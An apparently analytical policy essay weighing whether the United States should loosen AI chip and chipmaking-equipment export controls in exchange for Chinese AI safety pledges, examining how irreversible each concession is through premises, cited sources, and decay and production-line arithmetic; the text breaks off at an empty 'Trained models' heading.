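# Trading chip access for Chinese AI commitments: the problem of irreversible concessions

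## US chip controls and the AI talks with China in late 2026

Since October 2022 the United States has restricted sales to China of artificial intelligence (AI) chips and chipmaking equipment. AI chips, such as Nvidia's H20 and H200, are processors built to train or run AI models. Chipmaking equipment covers the machines, parts and servicing that a factory needs to make chips. Some analysts propose that Washington loosen these controls in return for Chinese commitments on AI safety. The main worry about such a trade is that the United States could not easily recover chips that had reached Chinese data centres, while Beijing could drop a policy pledge at any time.

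As of early December 2026, the trade is only a proposal. Neither government has publicly offered it, and American officials say the chip controls are not open to negotiation. The two governments hold talks on AI risk, and their leaders met three times in 2026, but so far the talks have not publicly addressed the chip dispute. In November, the United States tightened the controls four days before a summit.

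### What the United States controls

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an office of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces the chip controls. It issued the first broad set on 7 October 2022, covering advanced chips, computers that contain them and chipmaking equipment. A year later, its *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023) revised the equipment controls. BIS said in a press release that its 2023 rules aimed to restrict China's ability to buy advanced chips and to make those "critical for military advantage". The chip controls would be less effective without the equipment controls, since a country with the right machines can make chips it cannot buy.

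In December 2024 the bureau added high-bandwidth memory, the fast stacked memory that sits beside an AI chip's processor and feeds it data, to its export controls. The same rule widened the controls on chipmaking equipment and extended American jurisdiction to more products made outside the United States, according to Covington's *US Department of Commerce Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing* (2024). Jurisdiction over foreign-made products matters because most advanced chips are made in Asia. A chip that a foreign factory makes with American technology can fall under American rules, and it stays under them after a foreign company builds it into a server, according to The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026).

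The US has both tightened and loosened its chip controls. It banned sales of the H20 to China in 2025, later reversed the ban, and in January 2026 opened a path for sales of the stronger H200. The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have created a worldwide licensing system that sorted countries into tiers. It would also have controlled exports of certain model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model. The Trump administration never enforced the rule and formally rescinded it in November 2026.

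### Why compute matters

Compute is the computing power available for AI, measured as a stock of chips or as hours of use. Developers need it to train models and to run them. Training adjusts a model's weights using an enormous quantity of text and other data, and for the most capable models this occupies many thousands of chips for weeks or months. Running a model takes compute for every answer, so the size of a country's stock also limits how many people and automated systems can use a model at once.

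In *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), the Bureau of Industry and Security lists the uses that worry it: more effective conventional weapons and weapons of mass destruction, cyber-espionage, disinformation and the theft of algorithms. American officials focus on controlling compute because it is physical. Unlike algorithms or data, chips come from a small number of factories and are shipped across borders.

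In *A Changing Export Control Landscape*, a memo from the American think tank the Institute for Security and Technology, Tang and Tran (2026) cite an estimate that the H200 is about six times as powerful as the H20. They also cite an estimate that the January 2026 policy would let Chinese buyers acquire just under a million H200s, more than twice the number of comparable chips that researchers expected Chinese factories to make that year. That figure is the most the policy would allow, and Beijing has since let in only a capped number.

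How much Beijing would concede to have the controls relaxed depends partly on how much they hold China back, and analysts disagree about that. Daniel Remler of the Center for a New American Security calls them "the key obstacle to China's AI progress" in the Los Angeles Times' *A divided Trump team closes ranks ahead of AI talks with China*. Kyle Chan, who studies Chinese technology at the Brookings Institution, thinks Beijing has grown more comfortable with the existing controls as its own chip industry has improved. Both can be right, since the chip shortage may be hurting China badly even if Beijing expects to outgrow it.

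### How an export licence works

An export licence is government permission to sell a controlled item abroad. The government can refuse it, attach conditions to it or revoke it. The exporter applies to the bureau, describing the goods, the buyer and the intended use. The outcome depends heavily on the bureau's published review policy for that item and destination. Under a presumption of denial, the bureau refuses the application unless the applicant gives it a reason to approve. Under case-by-case review, it weighs each application without that presumption.

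In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved certain chips bound for China and Macau, including the H200, from a presumption of denial to case-by-case license review. Under the rule's text in the Federal Register (2026), the exporter must certify that the United States has enough supply of the product, that production for China will not take factory capacity away from American customers, and that the buyer has shown adequate security procedures. An independent laboratory in the United States must also test the chips.

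Tang and Tran describe further conditions. Total shipments to China may not exceed half of the equivalent shipments to US users. The licence holder must identify the downstream users, restrict resale and prevent unauthorised outsiders from using the chips remotely. Because the chips must pass through the American laboratory on their way from Taiwan, the US government can collect a 25 percent tariff on them.

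Some of these conditions apply before the sale, when the bureau can refuse it. Others concern what the buyer does afterwards inside China, and Tang and Tran doubt that the United States can check much of that. A buyer can redirect chips after import, shell companies can hide the real user, and Chinese policy deliberately blurs the line between civilian and military work.

### The November 2026 rule on remote access

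Remote access means renting chips in a data centre abroad and using them over a network. Until November 2026 this was a large gap in the controls. According to the law firm WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), the bureau had earlier advised that a company providing computing capacity as a service was not exporting anything to the customer. It therefore seemed that Chinese companies, which could not lawfully buy the best chips, could rent them in nearby countries. The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) connects this with the sudden rise of Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand among the world's top importers of AI chips.

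The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, had forecast that rented data centres overseas would supply nearly a third of China's advanced compute by the end of 2027, and smuggling another 7 percent, according to The Straits Times' *China's Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga*.

The Commerce Department released a rule on remote access to American AI technology on 15 November 2026, and it took effect on 19 November. The press release, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), unusually attributed the rule's text to the Treasury and the National Security Council. This was a sign of disagreement inside the administration, as Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had favoured a less restrictive approach. The rule uses "SI", for super intelligence, instead of "AI" because of a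 presidential order on the term.

The central provision requires a company to get a licence to export or transfer AI chips, or servers that contain them, if it knows they will go to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that gives Chinese companies access to a significant volume of compute. "Chinese" includes any company whose ultimate parent has its headquarters in China or Macau, and the same test applies to the other countries under a US arms embargo. The rule sets "significant" at 12 million units of total processing performance, a regulatory measure of a chip's maximum speed, which the bureau adds up across all the chips available to such customers. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) cites a TechCrunch calculation that this is roughly 750 H100 or H200 chips. Linked data centres count as one, so operators cannot avoid the threshold by spreading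 the work over several sites.

The rule also applies to chips after delivery. If a data centre in Malaysia bought its chips for local customers and later begins renting them to a Chinese company above the threshold, whoever makes that change needs a licence. Data centres that already served such customers have until mid-February 2027, 90 days from 19 November, to obtain one or "face future export restrictions". The bureau reviews applications case by case. It exempts commercial recommender systems, which pick products or videos for users of shops and social media.

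Besides restricting chip rental, the rule requires a licence when a data centre uses the chips to train models that it then supplies to Chinese companies, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026). Shipments of AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now need a licence unless the customer is an American company and the supplier files monthly reports.

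The rule faces two legal doubts. The bureau had supported a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, to bring rented compute under export law, which WilmerHale reads as a sign that the bureau once thought it lacked the power to do so. The bureau also now maintains that its 2023 rules already prohibited the practice. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) calls that claim contestable. The bureau is taking comments until 19 January 2027 and may revise the text. While the rule stands, however, Washington licenses rented compute, so it could in principle offer access to China.

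### The talks

The clearest precedent for linking chips to AI safety came from China. At talks in Geneva in May 2024, Chinese officials tied progress on AI safety to unwinding the chip controls, according to former Biden administration officials cited in The Korea Times' *Why US chip controls took a back seat at Xi-Trump summit* (2026). The US did not take up the idea.

In 2026 President Donald Trump and President Xi Jinping met in Beijing in May, in Washington in September and in Shenzhen in November. Shortly before the Washington summit, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Chinese Vice-Premier He Lifeng held talks in New York that produced a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The summit added a standing dialogue on AI risks but did not cover chips. The US Trade Representative, Jamieson Greer, said the US had taken "off the table" all export controls "that are national security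 issues", and that nobody had raised them in the New York talks either. China's list of eight results from the summit did not mention export controls.

Paul Triolo, a consultant on technology policy, suspects that the silence reflects politics in both capitals, where powerful groups would attack any visible concession. Chan favours the explanation that Beijing now cares less. Events around the November summit suggest that it still cares to some degree. China's Commerce Ministry said that the new rule violated understandings between the two leaders and threatened countermeasures. But on 24 November the ministry extended its pause on curbs on mineral exports to the United States, which kept the wider trade truce in place.

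Before Shenzhen, Bessent and He planned to discuss AI safety protocols, standards for testing advanced models and a direct line for AI emergencies, the Los Angeles Times reported. Few public results followed. China promised more cooperation on AI in its account, and Bessent said afterwards that the leaders had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor this agreement.

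Neither Trump's opening remarks nor China's account of the meeting mentioned AI chips. But CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* reports that Trump suggested to Fox News that week that the United States might allow sales of Nvidia's Blackwell chips in two or three years, once they were no longer the most advanced. Blackwell is a generation newer than the H200. Under that approach, the United States would relax controls as chips aged, without requiring any commitment from China.

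The two presidents expect to meet again at the Group of 20 summit near Miami on 14 and 15 December. *Trump-Xi-Gipfel in Miami* (2026), a German market report, lists AI regulation among the topics, along with trade and Taiwan, but it relies on other press accounts and mentions no bargain over chips. Congress may also limit the president's options. The Democrats won both chambers in November. In The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*, William Yang of the International Crisis Group says he expects them to press for stricter chip controls when the new Congress convenes in January.

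### What China might promise

Five kinds of Chinese commitment come up as the other half of the trade:

- Under incident notification, Beijing would promptly tell Washington about a serious AI accident, such as a system that escapes its operators' control.
- Under pre-release testing, Chinese developers would check advanced models for dangerous abilities before making them available.
- Limits on releasing model weights would stop developers from publishing the weights of the most capable models, which anyone can then copy and modify.
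- Limits on training runs would cap the compute that a developer may spend on one model, or require approval above some level.
- Inspections would let outsiders visit data centres or examine records to see whether China was keeping its other promises.

The official talks have reached the easier commitments on this list. The September channel resembles incident notification, although it does not by itself oblige anyone to use it, and testing standards were on the agenda for Shenzhen. The reported agendas do not include weights, training runs or inspections. Beijing agreed to the incident channel while the chip controls were not up for negotiation, so Washington obtained the first of the easier commitments without a visible concession on chips. The case for a trade, if there is one, therefore has to rest on the harder commitments.

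## The argument from irreversibility, premise by premise

Sebastian Mallaby, a journalist and senior fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, wants the United States and China to agree that governments will review powerful AI models before release and that developers will stop publishing the weights. In May 2026 he told The Wire China that if Washington had to remove or loosen the chip controls as a "sweetener" to get that agreement, it "would be a trade worth considering". He would not give up the controls unilaterally, and he thinks talks could begin with them still in place.

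Mallaby supported the controls in early 2023, but by 2026 he thought they had achieved little, because he estimated that Chinese developers were only about six months behind American ones. He is less sure that Beijing would agree to a deal. His impression that Chinese experts care about AI safety comes from an eight-day book tour and about 30 conversations, and his translator warned him that the Communist Party had little interest in anything except acceleration.

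Someone could share Mallaby's hopes for an agreement and still reject the trade, because of what each side would hand over. The argument runs like this:

1. The United States cannot recall chips, or the ability to make them, once it has delivered them.
2. China can withdraw a policy pledge at low cost.
3. After delivery, the United States has too little left to withhold if China withdraws its pledge.
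4. So the United States should not deliver chips or chipmaking equipment in return for a pledge.

The first premise is that transfers of chips and chipmaking equipment are irreversible, meaning that after delivery the giver cannot take back the benefit without unacceptable losses.

### Who has made the argument

No one appears to have published all four steps together. The parts come from several people, most of whom were arguing about something else.

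The core of the first premise comes from Feith (2026), a former senior director for technology at the National Security Council. He told the Senate Banking Committee that finished chips give China compute now, while chipmaking equipment lets it make advanced chips in the future. Selling equipment is therefore the harder concession to undo, because a factory keeps producing after the sales stop, although it still needs parts and servicing from abroad.

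*Hard Then, Harder Now* (2025) recounts a Cold War precedent. Toshiba of Japan and Kongsberg Gruppen of Norway sold the Soviet Union advanced milling machinery, in breach of the Western allies' joint export rules. The Soviet navy used it to make quieter propellers, which made Soviet submarines harder for NATO to track. By the time American investigators identified the sellers, the propellers were already in use. The case supports only the first premise, since Moscow had promised nothing in return.

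On the second premise, Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* describes how the two governments once jointly announced restraint in their use of AI. They negotiated the timing and context of the announcement, but not adherence to the policy. Each side already thought the restraint wise for its own reasons, so although either could easily have dropped the statement, neither had much reason to. The premise matters more for promises that China would keep only in exchange for chip access, which are the only promises worth trading chip access for.

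A broken promise can also do permanent damage. As Mallaby points out, nobody can take back a model's weights once users have downloaded them. Beijing could keep a pledge on weights for two years and then undo much of its value by allowing a single release.

Chris McGuire, who worked on the chip controls in the Biden White House, comes close to the third premise in *U.S.-China AI Race Escalates + Chip Bans Aren’t Working*, a Council on Foreign Relations podcast episode that Mallaby hosted. McGuire said that if the United States exported chips and later stopped, the effect would lag by "a few years". He also doubted that any state in America's position could trust its rival to keep its side of a deal after supplying that rival and falling behind.

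Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, reaches the same conclusion for a different reason. In The Wire China's *Walling Off China* (2025), he says that strong controls on chips and chipmaking equipment "should not be up for negotiation" because frontier AI brings strategic advantages that America should never surrender to a competitor. That reasoning would rule out the trade even if China could never break its promise.

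The four steps also depend on the unlisted assumption that what the United States gains while the pledge lasts is worth less than what it gave away. If China kept its promise for three years, and those turned out to be the most dangerous years, Washington might reasonably accept the loss.

### Verification, value and military use

Opponents of chip sales often raise other objections alongside irreversibility. These are separate problems, and they have different remedies.

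One problem is that Washington may be unable to tell whether Beijing is keeping its word. Amodei (2026), who runs the AI developer Anthropic, proposes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones on slowing AI development while "taking seriously the challenges of verifying compliance". Better inspections would ease this problem, but they would not bring any chips back. A pledge on model weights would be easy to check, because anyone can see when a Chinese company publishes its best model. But if China broke the pledge, the United States would still have no way to recover the chips it had supplied.

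A cloud provider can end a customer's access to rented compute, but Mallaby asked McGuire how anyone could do so without knowing which accounts were Chinese.

Another objection is that the two concessions are unequal in value. Anthropic made a similar case in a policy memo, as summarised by the news site Domino Theory. It argued that if Chinese models caught up with American ones, firms in both countries would feel pressure to release products sooner and spend less time on safety. Both governments might then hesitate to regulate. On this view, the trade could make AI less safe even if China kept its promise. Washington could respond by selling fewer chips or asking for more in return. Mallaby's case for the trade also depends on the value of the concessions, since he thinks the controls delay China so little that the US would lose little by relaxing them.

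Another objection concerns military use. Matt Pottinger, a deputy national security adviser in Trump's first term, told a House committee in January that H200 sales would "supercharge Beijing's military modernization", according to Nextgov's *Lawmakers worry over new rule that will allow sales of Nvidia’s H200* (2026). Testimony to the House Foreign Affairs Committee that month, published by the think tank FDD (2026), likens the sales to giving China the propulsion systems that keep American nuclear submarines quiet. This objection would apply equally to chips that the United States could switch off after a year, because the Chinese military could use them until then.

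### Stock and flow

The third premise, that the United States would have too little left to withhold, is the weakest of the three. Washington cannot take back what it has already delivered, but it can stop future deliveries, including new chips, spare parts, servicing and rented compute. The premise therefore fails wherever those deliveries still matter to the buyer.

Suppose the United States agreed to sell China 800,000 chips. If it shipped them all at once, China could break its promise the next day and lose nothing under the deal. If it shipped 200,000 a year, China would forfeit the remaining 600,000 by breaking its promise after the first year. The threat of withholding chips would weaken with each shipment, and after the last one it would depend on whether both sides expected another deal.

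There is good evidence that Chinese companies want American chips. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS 2026) reports that Chinese AI firms call the chip shortage the critical bottleneck to their progress. AI Frontiers' *Exporting Advanced Chips Is Good for Nvidia, Not the US* counts 103 models that Chinese developers created in a single year, 100 of them trained on American hardware.

Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, a research note of 2 December 2026, estimates how much difference future access makes. In its permissive scenario, Chinese firms rent American compute through the big US cloud companies. In its strict scenario, Washington polices rentals and smuggling and rolls back the H200 licences. For each scenario, the table gives the 2030 ratio of compute installed in the United States to all compute available to Chinese firms.

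| China's own chip production | Permissive policy | Strict policy |
|---|---|---|
| Grows slowly | 5 to 1 | 17 to 1 |
| Grows quickly | 3 to 1 | 5 to 1 |

Strict enforcement would cut China's compute relative to the United States by about 70 percent if its own factories do badly and about 40 percent if they do well. Even the smaller loss would give a threat some force. But in the strict scenario Washington tightens controls early. A cut-off in 2029, after years of outright sales, would hurt China less because it would keep the chips already delivered.

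Beijing's behaviour is harder to reconcile with a strong threat. After Washington allowed H20 sales again in July 2025, Chinese authorities told companies not to buy the chip, and Nvidia stopped making it, according to Brookings' *Ball game's over*. The H200 also had a slow start, and Stan (2026) found in *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two* that the licensed chips were still not moving in mid-September. Feith suggests that some officials may want to force Chinese developers onto Huawei's chips, while others may be holding out for Blackwell chips or already getting better chips through smuggling and rentals.

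Chinese companies want the chips, but the Chinese government would make the pledge. If the government is willing to let its companies go short of chips, a threat to stop deliveries will not worry it much. Chips would then also be a poor inducement to make the pledge, which counts against Mallaby's trade as well as the threat.

The third premise is strongest when the buyer badly wants one delivery and has little need for the next. Chipmaking equipment can create that situation because it lets China make its own chips. A sudden jump in AI capability could too. Rhodium Group describes a dispute over recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to build the next generation of AI. If models soon become able to build their successors without human help, and this gives the frontrunner a decisive lead, chips delivered just beforehand could settle the race and later shipments would hardly matter. If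 the effects are gradual, future deliveries keep their value.

Washington could also restrict trade beyond chips. Simon Goldstein and Peter Salib argue in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (2026) that the United States should be prepared to threaten to throttle trade to get a mutual agreement on slowing AI. That would give Washington more to withhold, but Beijing can retaliate. Feith says the administration shelved a 2025 rule extending restrictions to the subsidiaries of blacklisted companies after China threatened to respond. If Washington gave way then, Beijing might doubt that it would carry out a threat to punish a broken AI pledge.

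### Harder cases

China could make a pledge that is hard to undo by offering actions instead of words, such as admitting inspectors or destroying chips. The nearest published model is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), which proposes a coalition led by the United States and China. Its members would limit the computation used to train a model, track AI chips and check how their owners used them.

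Inspection weakens the second premise without removing it. Beijing could expel the inspectors, but everyone would notice, and Washington would have some warning before China could do much in their absence. The United States would also keep whatever the inspectors had learned about the location and size of Chinese data centres. Destroying chips is harder to reverse, but it is an odd thing to offer in exchange for new chips, which would replace them. It would make more sense for China to scrap hardware that outsiders cannot monitor and receive hardware that they can.

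**A one-off sale of ageing chips.** Selling chips that American developers have moved beyond can still be a large concession, because its size depends on what China could get otherwise. The H200 sales that the January policy allows would exceed two years of Chinese production at its 2026 rate. Huawei does not plan to release a chip close to the H200's performance until the end of 2027, according to *Regulations and implications of selling Nvidia’s H200 chips*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum.

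The chips would lose value as they aged, which weakens the first premise. But a single sale leaves no later deliveries to withhold, so the third premise applies in full. AI Frontiers' *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China* instead suggests pegging the quality of exported chips to what China can make itself and capping their number, as a way to keep a fixed American advantage in compute. If Washington repeated the sales each year, it would also have future deliveries it could withhold.

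Renting compute to China gives it access that the United States can later revoke. McGuire contrasts renting with exports on this point, arguing that if all Chinese AI work ran on American clouds, the United States could shut it off immediately, without a lag of a few years. The first premise no longer applies to the chips themselves, and the third fails because nearly all the value of the access is still to come.

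The irreversibility argument still applies to what customers have already done with rented compute. Feith notes that when Chinese companies rent chips abroad, most of the strategic benefit goes to China even though the hardware does not. *The Jensen Huang Panic*, a Hindustan Times opinion column, mentions Chinese engineers carrying hard drives of model software and training data through Southeast Asian airports. Ending a rental contract would not recover a model that the customer had already trained and copied.

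The same column cites a Reuters report that tighter American controls were slowing Chinese progress within weeks. If that is right, cutting off access can work much faster than the few years McGuire gives. But the evidence is second-hand, and the measures also limited distillation, the practice of training a model on a stronger model's outputs, so the effect may not have come from compute alone.

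### Who can undo which concession

The table sets out the concessions in these cases, assuming that the giver later wants to reverse them.

| Concession | Giver | Can the giver undo it? | What the other side keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chipmaking equipment | United States | No, though it can stop parts and servicing | The machines, and the chips they make |
| AI chips sold outright | United States | No, though it can stop later shipments | The chips, until they wear out or become obsolete |
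| Rented compute | United States | Yes, quickly, if it knows who the customers are | Models already trained |
| Pledge not to publish weights | China | Yes, at any time | Protection for the period in which China kept the pledge |
| Access for inspectors | China | Yes, but visibly | What the inspectors learned |
| Destruction of chips | China | Only by making or buying replacements | The delay while China replaces them |

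## What cannot be taken back: chips, equipment, know-how and trained models

When a deal ends, the buyer keeps the chips, the chipmaking machines, the skills its engineers have gained and any models it has trained. The United States cannot recall any of these, but they lose value at very different speeds. If the world's compute keeps growing at its present rate, a chip sale would lose most of its value to China within about three years. A production line would keep making chips, and the engineers who ran it could use what they had learned on the next line.

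### How long chips last

Nvidia has software that can report which country some of its chips are in, but it cannot switch them off, according to Tang and Tran. After a sale, Washington would have to wait for the chips to break or become outdated.

Estimates of how long AI chips last vary widely. *AI Chip Sales*, a database from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, treats a life of several years as normal but notes that the exact figure is controversial. Many chips sold in 2023 or earlier are probably still in service.

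*GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, makes the harsher assumption that 30 percent of compute wears out each year. The figure is based on Titan, a supercomputer that Oak Ridge National Laboratory ran from 2012 to 2019. Titan's 18,688 graphics processors (GPUs), the type of chip from which Nvidia's AI chips descend, lasted about 2.8 years on average before failing. They were several generations older than the H200, and the replacements that Oak Ridge installed in 2017 lasted longer, so 30 percent is better read as a pessimistic case than as a forecast.

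Most faults in AI chips interrupt the work without destroying the chip. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026) reports that when Meta trained its language model OPT-175B on 992 chips, it had to restart the training more than 105 times, about once every 14 hours. The paper also reports that memory errors are about three times as frequent on the H100, which is similar to the H200, as on the older A100.

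Operators keep spare machines to cover for failures. *Story of Two GPUs* (2025), which analyses two and a half years of errors on a large AI computing system, projects that operators would need 5 to 20 percent more capacity than the work itself requires. A Chinese company that could not order replacements would have to hold some of its chips in reserve, so it would get most, but not all, of the computing power it bought.

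### How quickly chips fall behind

Chips usually become a small part of the world's compute long before they break. By Epoch AI's estimates, Nvidia's Ampere generation, which includes the A100, supplied 87 percent of the computing power in Nvidia's AI chips at the end of 2022 and 21 percent at the end of 2024. The total computing power of the Ampere chips rose by about a tenth in those two years, but their share fell because Nvidia sold so many newer chips.

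The H200's generation is now being replaced too. By January 2026, most of Nvidia's AI revenue came from the newer B300 and less than a tenth from the H100, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026). Tang and Tran say that American data centres are already decommissioning H200s.

A chip that an American company retires can still do as much work per hour as it did when it was new. The company replaces it because a newer chip does more with the same electricity and floor space. A Chinese company that cannot buy the newer chip has much less reason to retire the old one.

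The H200's value to China therefore depends on what else Chinese companies could use. The comparison below is based on Epoch AI's sales data and uses peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic, a low-precision format that developers often use to run models.

| Chip | Maker | Peak speed compared with the H200 |
|---|---|---|
| H200 | Nvidia | 1 |
| Ascend 910C | Huawei | about 0.77 |
| Ascend 910B | Huawei | about 0.35 |
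| H20 | Nvidia | about 0.15 |

Huawei's figures are less certain than Nvidia's. Published speeds for the 910B range from nearly a fifth below their midpoint to nearly a fifth above it (You, Somala and Edelman, 2025, *AI Chip Sales Documentation*).

On these numbers, the H200 is nearly seven times as fast as the H20 but only 1.3 times as fast as Huawei's 910C. At a December 2025 briefing, published as the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Future of U.S. Chip Controls in the Global Tech Race*, McGuire called the H200 six times better than the best chip available to China. That is close to its lead over the H20 but hard to reconcile with its lead over Huawei's chips, unless peak speed is a poor measure of performance.

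Peak speed somewhat overstates how well Huawei's chips perform against the H200. Tang and Tran write that the H200 has more mature software, better networking across large clusters and more computing per watt, but that the gap narrows when Chinese companies tune their own chips and software to work together.

### A worked example of decay

Suppose that one sale gives China compute worth 10 percent of today's world stock. Assume that 5 percent of the chips fail each year and that the world stock triples each year. The sale's share of the world stock after *t* years is then:

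share = 10% × (0.95 ÷ 3)^t

After *t* years, the chips sold make up a share of the world stock equal to *s* × ((1 − *f*) ÷ *g*)^*t*, where *s* is their initial share, *f* is the fraction of chips that fail each year and *g* is the factor by which the world stock grows each year. With these assumptions, the share is about 3.2 percent after one year, 1.0 percent after two and 0.3 percent after three.

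The tripling matches 2025, when the stock grew about threefold by Epoch AI's estimate. More recent growth is slower. In November 2026, Epoch AI's *AI chips* put the growth of compute capacity over a year at 2.6 times. In October, Epoch AI had found that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter had grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024, down from roughly six times in 2023. The October figure covers only new chips, but if sales kept growing at that pace, the total stock eventually would too. Epoch AI also sees some signs of a further slowdown, though they are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull between chip generations.

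The table shows the example recalculated with the 2.6 figure, with *GATE*'s higher failure rate, and with a hypothetical slowdown in growth to 1.5 times a year. Every row starts from a sale equal to 10 percent of the world stock.

| Yearly growth of world stock | Chips failing each year | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 5% | 3.2% | 1.0% | 0.3% |
| 2.6 times | 5% | 3.7% | 1.3% | 0.5% |
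| 2.6 times | 30% | 2.7% | 0.7% | 0.2% |
| 1.5 times | 5% | 6.3% | 4.0% | 2.5% |

Growth in the world's computing capacity reduces the importance of chips already sold far more than chip failures do. The argument that chip sales are a temporary concession therefore depends mostly on the world continuing to build data centres at about the present rate.

It may also be better to compare a chip sale with China's stock than with the world's. Epoch AI estimates that about 10 percent of the world's AI compute has ended up in China since 2022, counting Chinese-made chips. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* puts the share at about an eighth, counting compute Chinese companies rent abroad. A sale equal to 10 percent of the world stock would therefore nearly double what China has.

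If the rest of China's compute then grew 2.6 times a year, the sale would add about 37 percent to it after one year and only 5 percent after three. If China's compute grew 1.5 times a year, the sale would still add about 25 percent after three years. So the chips would keep their value longest for a buyer that struggled to get more, which is the position the controls try to keep China in.

The sales that Washington has allowed so far are smaller than the one in the example. The world stock passed 15 million H100-equivalents (each the computing power of one H100) around the start of 2026. If it grew 2.6-fold in a year, it would reach about 39 million. The January policy allows at most just under a million H200s, which would be about 2.5 percent of that.

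In November 2026 a House committee said that the United States had approved sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China in six months, according to a Reuters headline listed by the Council on Foreign Relations. Approved chips are not necessarily delivered. According to the Institute for Progress, Nvidia had made only about 250,000 new H200s by early March, when it reportedly stopped production to wait for Beijing to approve imports. Even that number is a large addition by Chinese standards, since You and colleagues estimate Huawei's entire 2025 AI chip output at about 530,000 H100-equivalents.

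### Why the first year may matter most

China would get most of the benefit of a chip sale early. If the world stock of chips grows 2.6-fold each year and 5 percent of the sold chips fail each year, the sale's share of the world stock falls by about 63 percent a year. About 63 percent of the sale's total benefit, measured by adding up that share over the life of the chips, would therefore come in the first year. A government that regretted the sale after twelve months could prevent at most the remaining 37 percent or so.

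A short lead at a decisive moment, such as the start of recursive self-improvement or a crisis over Taiwan, may matter more than a country's share of compute three years later. This is a serious objection to taking comfort from the decay example.

Nobody can say with confidence whether such a moment is close. A seller who is unsure has reason to worry more about the first year than the decay figures alone would warrant.

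### Selling the means to make chips

Suppose the United States sells China a production line, the set of machines in a factory that turns silicon wafers into finished chips. Each year the line makes chips equal to 2 percent of today's world stock. If no chips failed, its total output would match the one-off sale after five years and keep growing.

The table adds a failure rate of 5 percent a year to both cases. It shows working chips as a percentage of today's stock, assuming each year's output arrives at the end of the year.

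| | After 1 year | After 3 years | After 5 years | After 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-off sale of chips | 9.5% | 8.6% | 7.7% | 6.0% |
| Production line | 2.0% | 5.7% | 9.0% | 16.1% |

In the fifth year, the number of chips in service from the line passes the number from the sale, and after ten years it is nearly three times as large. It would level off at 40 percent of today's stock, when as many chips fail each year as the line makes.

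But a production line's fixed output also becomes a smaller share of a growing world stock. If the stock grew 2.6-fold each year, the sale and the line's output would each amount to less than 0.1% of it after five years. The line is the bigger concession only if its owner can improve it, expand it or build others like it, or if growth in the world stock slows enough for a steady supply to matter.

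Chipmaking machines also last much longer than AI chips. Factories commonly run them for decades, and there is a second-hand market for old ones. But advanced machines need replacement parts, software updates and regular recalibration, and the manufacturer's engineers do much of this work. A seller's closest substitute for recalling a machine is to refuse parts and servicing.

How many chips a production line makes after servicing ends depends on how fast its output declines. If it made chips equal to 2 percent of today's stock in the first year and its output then fell by a fifth each year, it would make 6.7 percent of today's stock over five years and, if it ran indefinitely, approach 10 percent, as much as the one-off sale. If its output instead halved each year, the total would never exceed 4 percent. In either case, the seller could take back some of the value, but far from all of it.

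A partial test came in October 2022, when new American rules restricted US citizens and companies from supporting advanced chip factories in China. The American equipment makers KLA and Lam Research paused support for machines already installed at the Chinese company Yangtze Memory Technologies, but the factory kept producing. This one case is weak evidence, because Yangtze Memory makes storage chips rather than AI chips, and a factory can get by for a while on its own technicians, stockpiled parts and other suppliers. A cut-off would hurt more if Japan and the Netherlands, the other main sources of advanced equipment, also enforced it.

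A buyer that expected a cut-off could stockpile parts, train its own technicians and buy extra machines to strip for spares. Washington would have the most leverage early on, while the maker's engineers were still installing the machines and getting the line to work. A cut-off in the first year could still destroy much of the value of an unfinished line, whereas chips are useful almost as soon as they arrive.

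### Know-how

A modern chip goes through hundreds of manufacturing steps, and a small error in any of them can ruin it. The yield is the fraction of chips on a wafer that work. A new production line usually starts with a low yield, and engineers raise it by tracing defects to particular steps, adjusting the machines and trying again. They can write down some of what they learn, but the rest is experience they gain mainly by running a line.

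Washington cannot take this knowledge back once Chinese engineers have it, though the seller can refuse to teach them more. The engineers can carry it to another factory, teach it to new staff or use it with machines from a different supplier. They can also help Chinese toolmakers by showing where a domestic machine falls short of the foreign one beside it.

Know-how can also make up for worse equipment. If a factory lost a third of its wafer output because it could not get spare parts, but its engineers raised the yield from 40 to 60 percent, it would produce as many working chips as before, since two-thirds of 60 is 40. This is one reason to doubt that an unserviced line would decline as steadily as the arithmetic above assumes.

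Some of what engineers learn applies only to one model of machine, and some goes out of date when the industry moves to a new generation of chips. They also cannot practise steps that need machines they have never had. Even so, their know-how probably lasts longer than the equipment they gained it on.

Selling finished chips transfers much less know-how than selling chipmaking equipment. A company that runs a data centre full of H200s learns how to manage large clusters and work with Nvidia's software, but very little about how to make an H200. This is a good reason for export controls to treat chips and chipmaking equipment separately, even when the two would add the same amount of compute.

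### Trained models

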